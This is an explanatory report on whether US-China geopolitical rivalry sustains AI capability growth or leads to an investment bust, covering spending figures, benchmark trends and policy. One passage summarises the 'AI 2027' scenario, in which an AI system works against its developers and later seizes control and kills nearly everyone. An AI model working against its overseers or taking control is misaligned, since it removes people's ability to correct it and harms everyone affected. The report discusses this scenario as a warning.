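# Whether geopolitical competition sustains or stalls AI capability growth

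## What drives AI capability growth, and what rivalry, bust and stall mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems like ChatGPT learn from vast amounts of data, using large numbers of specialised chips. They have improved quickly since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies have spent more on them every year. AI is now on track to become the largest investment boom in American history, ahead of the railways, the highways and the internet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?* (2026). Meanwhile, the governments of the United States and China have come to see leadership in AI as a matter of national power. Analysts disagree about how this competition affects the pace of technical improvement, partly because they use a few words loosely.

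### Rivalry, bust and stall

Rivalry means competition between states for AI leadership. Competition between companies is different, and would continue even if every government lost interest in AI. The two are hard to separate in practice because states compete largely through their companies.

States competing in AI can also have different goals. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American strategy that concentrates on the most advanced chips and models, and a Chinese strategy that leans towards deployment, spreading cheap, "good enough" models quickly through the domestic economy and exporting them. Richard Gray and Michael Gary draw a similar contrast in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), though they doubt that China's lead in deployment is real, since surveys of AI use in the two countries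 contradict one another. A state can therefore compete hard in AI without doing much to advance the best models. Many smaller powers have a more modest goal, sovereign AI, meaning computing or models that no foreign government can cut off.

Capability growth is the rate at which the best AI systems improve on measured tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the best measured capability of its time. A bust is a sharp, lasting fall in AI share prices and in the money available for AI investment. A stall is a marked, lasting slowdown in capability growth, regardless of share prices.

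A bust and a stall need not arrive together. In autumn 2026, share prices fell while AI capability rose. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their quarterly results, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. On 9 November the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model to that date on the index described below. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic must have done much of the work on that model before prices fell. It was also not yet a bust, because the four companies had barely changed their spending plans. However, 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler (one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres) to announce a spending cut within six months, according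 to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

The reverse can happen too. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the best score on the same index hardly moved, while shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, more than tripled. Eleven months is too short to count as a stall, and rival developers were catching up with OpenAI's GPT-4 during that time. But the flat scores did not deter investors, who were paying for revenue they expected later.

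### The inputs to capability growth

Compute, algorithmic efficiency, data and researchers drive most AI capability growth. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. A developer that doubles its compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times as much effective compute.

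Money affects compute most directly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In 2023 they grew about sixfold. Extra money cannot raise supply immediately, because chip factories and power stations take time to build. Governments can also strongly affect supply by blocking chip sales and by speeding up or delaying permits for data centres and power lines.

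Algorithmic efficiency is harder to buy or command. It comes from researchers testing ideas, and most of their experiments need compute, so richer laboratories can test more. A government can fund this work, but it struggles to keep the results within its borders once they appear in papers or in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

The supply of data and researchers depends on both company spending and public policy. Companies can license text and pay experts to write problems with checkable answers, while governments set the rules on copyright and on moving data across borders. High salaries move researchers between companies within weeks but do little in the short run to increase the total number of capable people. Immigration rules and universities change that total over years.

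How much each input contributes is less certain than the list suggests. Some evidence comes from perplexity figures that OpenAI published in 2026. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), and it tracks pretraining, the first and most general phase of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in the figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. Even if the reading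 is right, compute still matters, because the later stages of training and long reasoning use a great deal of it.

In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated the compute, power and data that training would need for progress to stay on trend until 2030, and judged that each possible bottleneck could probably be overcome. In an assessment of Anthropic dated 5 November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, according to a summary by Globaia. METR's view of those bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the finding.

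Epoch AI concludes from its extrapolations that large advances in AI have come from exponentially larger inputs. If that continues to hold, steady capability growth requires spending to keep rising, or efficiency to improve faster to make up the difference. A plateau in investment could then be enough to slow progress at the frontier, even without a bust.

### How much companies spend

Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. The usual count covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at a little over $640 billion as of January. The range was $720–745 billion by July and $720–740 billion after the October results. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering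 capacity. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range.

The Council on Foreign Relations puts the year's total at $800 billion or more, 94% above 2025. The two figures do not conflict, because the higher one includes a fifth company, Oracle. How far the total depends on the list of companies is plain from figures that the German investor site Aktiencheck compiled in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026):

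| Company | Planned investment, 2026 ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 200 | 420 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 590 |
| Meta | 140 | 730 |
| Oracle | 92.5 | 822.5 |
| SpaceX | 85.6 | 908.1 |
| CoreWeave | 38 | 946.1 |
| Nebius | 27 | 973.1 |

These figures are midpoints of company forecasts, and the periods do not quite match because Oracle's figure is for its financial year to May 2027. SpaceX also builds rockets, so not all of its spending is for AI. The four-company range is therefore safer for comparisons over time, while the longer list better reflects the size of the whole effort.

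Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's analysis of their official filings. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while the others drew on reserves or raised money. When companies build with outside money, changes in investor sentiment can affect construction.

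None of these totals includes a Chinese company, so they don't show how much more the United States spends than China. JPMorganChase calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming", but it also warns that the two governments and the companies under them have little incentive to disclose progress or constraints. The nearest firm comparison is in hardware. Epoch AI's count by country in *The Epoch Brief* shows that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That seven-to-one ratio is not a reliable guide to relative spending, because chips and electricity cost different amounts in the two countries and a count by location misses any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

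### How fast capability has grown

Single tests of AI wear out quickly, because models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test and s the steepness of its curve. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the overlapping results of many models, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing alone. A gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so changes in slope show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

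| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

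The first six scores come from Epoch AI's table of the frontier and the last two from its November newsletter, after a change in statistical method that moved scores by about one point on average. New test results also shift scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra from an earlier edition. Differences of two or three points between neighbouring models deserve little weight.

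The long rise is much larger than that noise. The frontier gained about 48 points in the three years and eight months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, or 13 a year, and most of the gain came late. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An Epoch AI analysis that used older data dates the change to April 2024 and finds a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. Claude Fable 5.2 is above the recent trend, though Bogaart and her colleagues caution that it is one data point. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete on METR's tests. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling about every four months.

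The speed-up in capability growth came while growth in new computing capacity slowed from about sixfold to 2.5 times a year. Capability growth evidently does not track chip deliveries exactly, and a change of method can outweigh slower growth in computing capacity for a time.

High scores also overstate usefulness in some respects. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The index is therefore a poor guide to how much AI progress is worth to a business, though it is a good gauge of whether the best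 models are still improving.

### The rivalry in outline, and three views of it

In 2017 China's government published a plan to catch up with the leading AI nations by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022 the American government imposed export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it) on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was much closer in capability to American models than many had assumed Chinese models were. The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in American data centres. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026.

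The acceleration of 2024 came before both DeepSeek's R1 and Stargate, so neither can have caused it. Rivalry may have affected growth since, and analysts hold three broad positions on its role. Some argue that governments afraid of falling behind will keep giving AI permits, power, contracts and money even when investors lose confidence, so capability growth will continue. Others argue that the same fear drives companies and states to build far ahead of the revenue needed to pay for it, which makes a bust more likely and could bring a stall with it. Still others argue that AI companies are mainly trying to win customers and keep up with one another, so growth would continue without geopolitical rivalry but would falter, even with it, if customers stopped paying.

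## The case that rivalry sustains AI progress

Investors pay for AI because they expect to make money from it. Governments can have a second motive, the fear that a rival state will gain military or economic power over them. People who think rivalry sustains capability growth base their case on this difference. In January 2025, Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, called AI a "war no country can lose" and said winning was "more important than profits" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Billionaire investor Ray Dalio warns the U.S. won't 'be competitive in manufacturing'*).

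### The spending floor

A private investor funds a data centre only if its expected revenue exceeds its cost. A government that fears losing to a rival also counts the damage it would avoid, so it may reasonably fund one that will never earn its cost back. The rival reasons the same way, and neither wants to stop first. If investors lose confidence, both governments can maintain funding by buying AI services, lending to companies or guaranteeing their debts. Spending then falls only to the level that governments will support, a minimum that markets alone would not provide.

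The argument matters most if AI fails to pay for itself, and so far spending has run well ahead of income. The American build-out averages 3.6% of GDP a year, according to *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026).

The economist Jason Furman, who doubts that anyone can win the AI race, suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that most users will increasingly get by with models far short of the best, but that in cybersecurity and military espionage the second best "just may not work". If he is right, governments could keep paying for frontier models after most ordinary customers stop needing them.

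Critics of the AI companies describe much the same mechanism. The AI Now Institute, a policy organisation that wants tighter control of the industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that talk of a race with China brings American companies state patronage and makes them too strategically important to fail. Amba Kak, its co-executive director, goes further in *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here?*, where she describes the government as "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what".

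Rivalry does not guarantee that governments will rescue AI companies. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, publicly ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that other companies would take the place of any that failed. Even a floor under spending would not guarantee continued growth, since a plateau could be enough to slow progress.

### Public money and purchasing

The clearest American statement of the case is the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it with the space race. The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to a White House release (2025).

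Several of these actions would make the government a bigger customer. Agencies would give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit from them, and would use a common purchasing system to choose easily among models. The Department of Defense would sign agreements guaranteeing it priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Such contracts give developers income that does not depend on consumers or the stock market. However, the plan has no budget of its own, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes its goals as nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*.

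President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, by executive order in November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he cited the race for technological dominance and called for an effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the work, which links the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories and aims to double the productivity of American research.

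In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and 278 selected projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies will contribute, some with datasets and research facilities as well as awards. The announcement gives no figure for money already spent. Most of the work applies AI to medicine, energy, materials and weapons, so little of it would directly improve frontier models. One exception is a project to design more efficient AI chips.

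Stargate's announced budget is a hundred times larger, but the money is private. Trump announced the project at the White House in January 2025 beside the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The companies promised to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up the supply of electricity. By September 2025 the partners had plans for sites with nearly seven gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years. All of these amounts are planned rather than actual spending. In Stargate, the government encouraged private investment, which supports the floor argument less than replacing it would.

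In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Gray and Gary, writing for CSIS, worry that picking winning companies in this way could limit competition and misdirect capital.

China's AI Plus policy relies more on creating demand. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 and set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Ministries and provinces are supposed to bring AI into industry, research, consumer services and government. The policy includes no spending total, and one would be hard to compile because, according to CSIS, 80% of the contest for state support takes place at the local level.

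More is known about the state's investment funds. Chinese "guidance funds" put public money into favoured industries, usually alongside private money. They invested an estimated 17.57 trillion rupees (about $184 billion) in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year, according to Stanford University AI Index figures cited in Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Two months later the government announced a venture capital fund meant to attract about one trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. These two figures are the funds' intended sizes, and it is unclear how much has reached AI companies since 2023.

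The Chinese state also supports share prices. Its measures include a swap programme for securities firms, investment funds and insurers, and loans that help listed companies buy back their own shares. These measures are the closest either country comes to putting a floor under share prices, though they cover listed companies in general and do not target AI.

### Power, permits and rules

Governments can also help AI developers without paying them. In the Action Plan, the White House complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The plan proposes to exempt more data-centre work from detailed environmental review and to open federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them. It also proposes to expand the use of FAST-41, a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects, and to keep existing power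 stations from closing early. Trump signed a separate order to speed up federal permits for data centres the same month, one of several listed in the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

The Pinsker Centre's opinion piece *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* reports that China's government has increased energy subsidies for data centres and that developers there plan to invest $37 billion in a 760-acre "data island" at Wuhu. Cheaper electricity and faster construction let a given budget buy more compute, but in the United States, state and local authorities hold much of the power to approve or block data centres.

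Rivalry also gives governments a reason to resist rules that would slow developers down. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI soon after taking office. His Action Plan tells agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. It also proposes limiting AI funding for states whose regulations might make that funding less effective.

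Both parties share this preference. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) says that both administrations combined relatively light oversight with targeted investment in chips and energy and wider use of AI in government. This continuity is some of the better evidence for the case, because companies plan data centres years ahead and could not rely much on a minimum level of support that disappeared with each change of president.

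Technology executives and investors have promoted the idea of an AI race to politicians. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Both men stood to gain from public support or lighter rules, so their warnings are poor evidence of how much the government will spend. However, their success in Washington suggests that the argument influences policy.

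Even executives who want more caution cite rivalry with China as a reason to keep developing AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay around the start of December 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). In the same essay, he called for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

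### Learning from the rival

Each country's advances can also help the other directly. Furman expects the United States and China to keep learning from and copying one another. Once a laboratory knows a rival has solved a problem, it can spend money on the same problem with less fear that it is impossible. The work also costs less if the rival has published its method or released an open-weight model. DeepSeek did both with R1, and American researchers were soon reproducing parts of its approach.

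The American government's AI Action Plan asks the intelligence agencies to collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. News of a Chinese breakthrough would then reach the people who set budgets in Washington as well as the engineers who could copy it.

Of these mechanisms, learning from competitors depends least on rivalry between states, because OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, learn from each other in the same way. Easy copying can also discourage investment, since a company or government gains less from leading if others catch up within months. If rivalry made both countries more secretive, each could learn less from the other.

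### Rivalry in two forecasts

Two widely read forecasts use rivalry to explain why AI progress would continue despite obstacles. The first is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that the American government would become deeply involved as officials grasped the military importance of such systems, and that some form of state project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He considered a healthy American lead over China essential, partly because it would leave time for safety work.

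Aschenbrenner also expected AI investment to reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027. The combined 2026 plans of the eight companies in Aktiencheck's list already come close to that, so the forecast looks good. But private companies are making nearly all of this investment. The state project he predicted, which is the mechanism that interests people who believe rivalry puts a floor under AI progress, does not yet exist.

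*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives rivalry a more decisive role. In the story, China's government gathers its leading AI researchers into one national effort and steals a model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In late 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because China is only about two months behind, and the AI systems eventually take control and kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer this as a warning, but the plot depends on the claim that fear of a rival can override even a very strong reason to stop.

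In early 2026, the team behind the scenario graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This result is useful for judging the scenario's timing but provides little evidence about rivalry, because the decisive events of the race ending are set in late 2027 and beyond.

### When money or votes run short

A government that wants to win may still be unable to pay, and the Genesis Mission already shows the difficulty. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, notes that Trump's order gives Congress no formal role and makes the programme "subject to available appropriations". FedScoop reported that Carl Coe, the Department of Energy's chief of staff, said in 2026 that the White House had allocated a good amount but "we need a lot more". Replacing a large part of private AI investment would be far harder, because the build-out costs 3.6%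 of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on defence.

Political support for AI development may run out before funding does. Data centres became a core issue for many voters in the November 2026 elections, the Los Angeles Times reports, and legislators in Washington and many states are drafting new rules for AI. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers have three conflicting goals: to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation.

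A market crash could make both problems worse. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes in *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that federal debt is already about twice as large relative to the economy as before the 2008 financial crisis. He expects that in a recession, powerful interests would press for better economic relations with China and looser export controls. American resolve might therefore weaken just when it was needed to sustain AI progress, so he wants Congress to write some protections into law beforehand.

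People who hold the rivalry view have two main replies. The first is that much of the help costs little and needs no new law. *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy* describes how Trump pursued his AI policy through an action plan and executive orders, and a president can speed up federal permits or relax federal rules without asking Congress for a large budget. The second is that governments raise very large sums when they believe their security is at stake. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP during the Second World War.

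The reply about cheap measures is sound but limited, because a faster permit does little for a company that cannot raise the money to build. The reply about borrowing depends on voters and legislators coming to see AI as they saw a world war, and there is no sign of that yet in the 2026 elections.

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so they may find it easier to maintain support through a downturn. Their record is mixed, however. Gray and Gary report that about a quarter of the industries that have received Chinese state subsidies kept them for more than a decade, but 34% had support for only one year.

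## The case that rivalry leads to a bust

The fear that keeps governments paying for AI could also lead states and companies to build too much of it. Commentators who make this argument often conflate two claims. One is that rivalry causes a bust by pushing construction beyond what customers will pay for. The other is that a bust, whatever its cause, would shift power between states, most likely from the United States to China.

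Most commentary argues that a bust would help China, not that rivalry would cause one. In an article for ORF Middle East, Pranoy Jainendran writes that rivalry between the United States and China "significantly fuels concerns" about an AI bubble. But he mostly describes firms competing and investors fearing to miss out, and much of the article is about what China would gain. The two claims are independent, since China could benefit from a bust caused by ordinary greed, and rivalry could lead to a bust that hurt both countries equally.

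### Allison's "cosmic bet"

Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, comes closer to making the first claim. He wrote in Foreign Policy in August 2026 that the United States was staking everything on beating China in AI. He called this America's "cosmic bet", as quoted by the Greek organisation CFIR.

Allison sees three forces behind the bet. AI companies are chasing trillions of dollars, prestige and influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other economic officials hope AI will raise productivity enough to rescue the public finances, since the federal deficit is close to 6% of GDP and interest payments exceed the defence budget. National security strategists believe the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work, will gain a decisive and irreversible advantage.

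Only the third force is rivalry, and Allison says the strategists took that belief from the technology companies. The fiscal motive would exist without China. In *USA und China*, the historian Harold James reports that American government debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026 and that servicing it takes almost a fifth of federal spending. He thinks China also has a domestic motive, because it needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce. Allison's account therefore explains why the bet is so large, but it doesn't show how much smaller the bet would be without the rivalry.

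By his figures, AI companies made up more than 40% of the American stock market's value before SpaceX went public in June, and he expected that share to pass half if OpenAI and Anthropic went public at the valuations then forecast. AI companies also produced 85% of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, and AI start-ups received more than 80% of the world's venture capital in the first half of the year.

His claim that AI data centres account for half of all American business investment looks doubtful. Peck estimates that the whole build-out costs 3.6% of GDP, and business investment normally runs at 13% or 14% of GDP. The share therefore seems closer to a quarter, which is still large for one technology.

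Allison asks whether a prudent investor would put so much into a single industry. He cites Ray Dalio, who has called it immature to pour money into a volatile new sector. Allison adds that chipmakers are investing in their own customers, who use the money to buy more chips. He also cites a Bain analysis, reported in Forbes, which found that technology companies need another $2 trillion of AI revenue to profit from what they are deploying.

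If the hoped-for productivity gains fail to arrive, Allison expects damage well beyond the technology industry. According to the summary that the Chinese site Huxiu published with its translation, the shock could exceed those of 2000 and 2008, and might even repeat the depression that followed 1929. It would also disrupt American defence investment and badly weaken the world's confidence in American power. These warnings about the severity of a bust add no evidence about its likelihood.

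### How rivalry could cut the return on a data centre

The argument needs a path from rivalry between states to disappointed investors. A rough formula for a data centre's yearly return helps to separate the possible paths:

return = (price × usage − running costs) / cost of building

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and takes in $3 billion a year at full use. At full use, it earns $2 billion a year after running costs and repays the construction cost in five years. At 60% use, with the same running costs, it earns $0.8 billion a year and takes twelve and a half years. If prices then fall by a third, it earns $0.2 billion a year and takes fifty years. Newer chips can make older ones uncompetitive within a few years, so the owner would probably never recover the money.

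Rivalry could reduce the return by encouraging construction before customers are ready to pay, leading several states to build the same capacity, closing foreign markets, or bringing in cheaper competitors. These effects can compound, as the falls in usage and price do in the example.

#### Building for a strategic prize

A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may want construction to continue after it stops making commercial sense. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by ifeng, Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, and that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country. Taken literally, that view would justify almost any amount of spending on AI.

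The presenter of the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* notes that the Trump administration often uses the AI race with China to justify its help with energy and regulation. That help makes data centres easier to build but doesn't bring in more customers.

Private companies pay for nearly all of the American build-out, and their investors want a profit. Rivalry has to influence those investors before it can cause much overbuilding. It might do so by leading them to expect a government rescue if projects fail. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge less interest on risky projects, so more of those projects go ahead. The prospect of support meant to prevent a bust could then make the eventual bust larger, especially if the support never comes. In 2025 David Sacks tried to discourage this expectation by ruling out a bailout, but it's hard to tell how many investors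 believed him.

The strategists could also be wrong about how much being first is worth. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that some people expect rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. If rivals can copy quickly, much of the money spent on being first may be wasted.

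#### Several states paying for the same capacity

One data centre can serve customers in many countries, so a single world market could meet demand with relatively few sites. If each government insists on sovereign AI, countries will build more capacity in total and some of it will stand idle. Ian Bremmer says in *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* that many governments are already wary of depending too much on the United States.

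American policy also adds computing capacity abroad. Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Those sales help American chipmakers now, but the data centres that use the chips may later compete with American ones for customers.

So far this duplication is probably too small to cause a bust on its own. Most new AI compute is in the United States, and much of the rest serves real local demand. Nor is China matching American spending, as a rival would in a classic arms race. Allison reports that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as the American hyperscalers. Zee News, citing Goldman Sachs, reports that the leading Chinese internet companies planned to spend about $70 billion on infrastructure in 2026, or 15–20%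 of the American total expected at the time.

#### Closed markets

Data centres and chip factories have large fixed costs, so they pay off sooner when their owners can sell to the whole world. Rivalry shrinks that market. American export controls have cost Nvidia sales in China, and some officials accepted such losses from the start. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, cites interviews by the China scholar Graham Webster, who found that the Biden administration was making a high-stakes bet on holding China back and that lost exports were part of the cost.

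In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul estimates that a complete economic separation from China would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. AI would account for only part of that loss, which averages roughly $100 billion a year across the whole economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest more than seven times that annual loss in 2026. Losing the Chinese market would make their investment harder to recoup, but most of the revenue investors are counting on has to come from elsewhere.

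Washington may also put some of that other revenue at risk. Bremmer welcomes Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals with partner countries, but doubts it is wise to tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. Governments may hesitate to commit to a president's policy that might not last.

Closed markets can also protect American companies. If the United States and its allies kept out Chinese models, American developers would lose some foreign customers but face less price pressure at home. Rivalry can therefore weaken the price competition that is supposed to cause the bust.

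### Cheap Chinese models and American prices

Chinese open-weight models are the most easily measured threat to American developers' revenue. Cloud companies can host these models without paying the companies that developed them, and they compete to offer them at low prices. Customers who find such a model good enough have little reason to pay more for an American one.

In late July 2026 DeepSeek upgraded its V4 model, which Allison says could then match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on complex programming. He cites an Axios comparison in which the same amount of output cost $25 from Claude and about 28 cents from DeepSeek. Just before the upgrade, OpenAI had cut the price of its fastest model for heavy workloads by 80%, three weeks after launching it. At the new price, OpenAI would have to sell five times as much of that model's output to earn the same revenue.

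Chinese models have also won many users. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites April 2026 rankings in which Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. By August, Allison reported that Chinese models handled nearly two-thirds of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

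He gives no source for that share, and it should be treated with caution. Rankings from a service like OpenRouter leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also favour cheap models, because customers can afford to use them more.

Even if the two-thirds figure is right, it is weak evidence of who gets the money. If Chinese models handled two-thirds of all tokens at DeepSeek's price and American models handled the rest at Claude's, the Chinese developers would receive only about 2% of the revenue. That is an extreme case, since many American models cost far less than Claude Opus 4.8, but it shows that a company can keep most of the revenue after losing most of the volume.

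The greater danger to American developers is having to cut their own prices. OpenAI's 80% cut may be an example, although competition from other American companies or a fall in its own costs could also explain it. If the cost of running a model falls as fast as its price, the developer's profit on each sale need not shrink much.

Revenue is a better test than price cuts of whether the pressure is doing harm, because cheaper AI can attract enough extra use to raise a developer's income. In mid-2026, investors did not seem to expect a collapse. Anthropic filed in June for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to the introduction to Niall Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026). The filing came 17 months after DeepSeek released R1, so the valuation counts against the idea that cheap models had already ruined the American AI business.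 But it reflects expected income rather than money earned, and it came before both DeepSeek's July upgrade and the autumn fall in share prices.

It is also unclear how much state rivalry contributes to the low prices. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive commercial industry. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract customers to its cloud business, and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. These companies would have good reasons to undercut American prices even if their government were not competing with the United States.

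The pressure may ease if Chinese developers fall behind. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, cites a Reuters report that tighter American controls on chips and distillation (training one model on another's output) were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. Asia Society and The Cipher Brief had put the gap between the two countries' best models at only two or three months. Controls can't take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but American developers could charge more if their newest models became clearly better again.

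### Who would gain from a bust

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) gives the clearest statement of the claim that a bust would shift power to China. American companies that ran short of money would lay off staff, raise prices and turn to military contracts, where income is more reliable. They would leave much of the world market to Chinese companies, which already offer smaller and cheaper open models and draw on state funding as well as private capital. Poorer countries would adopt those models and then find them expensive to replace as they built more services on them, so Chinese systems could become the standard across much of the world.

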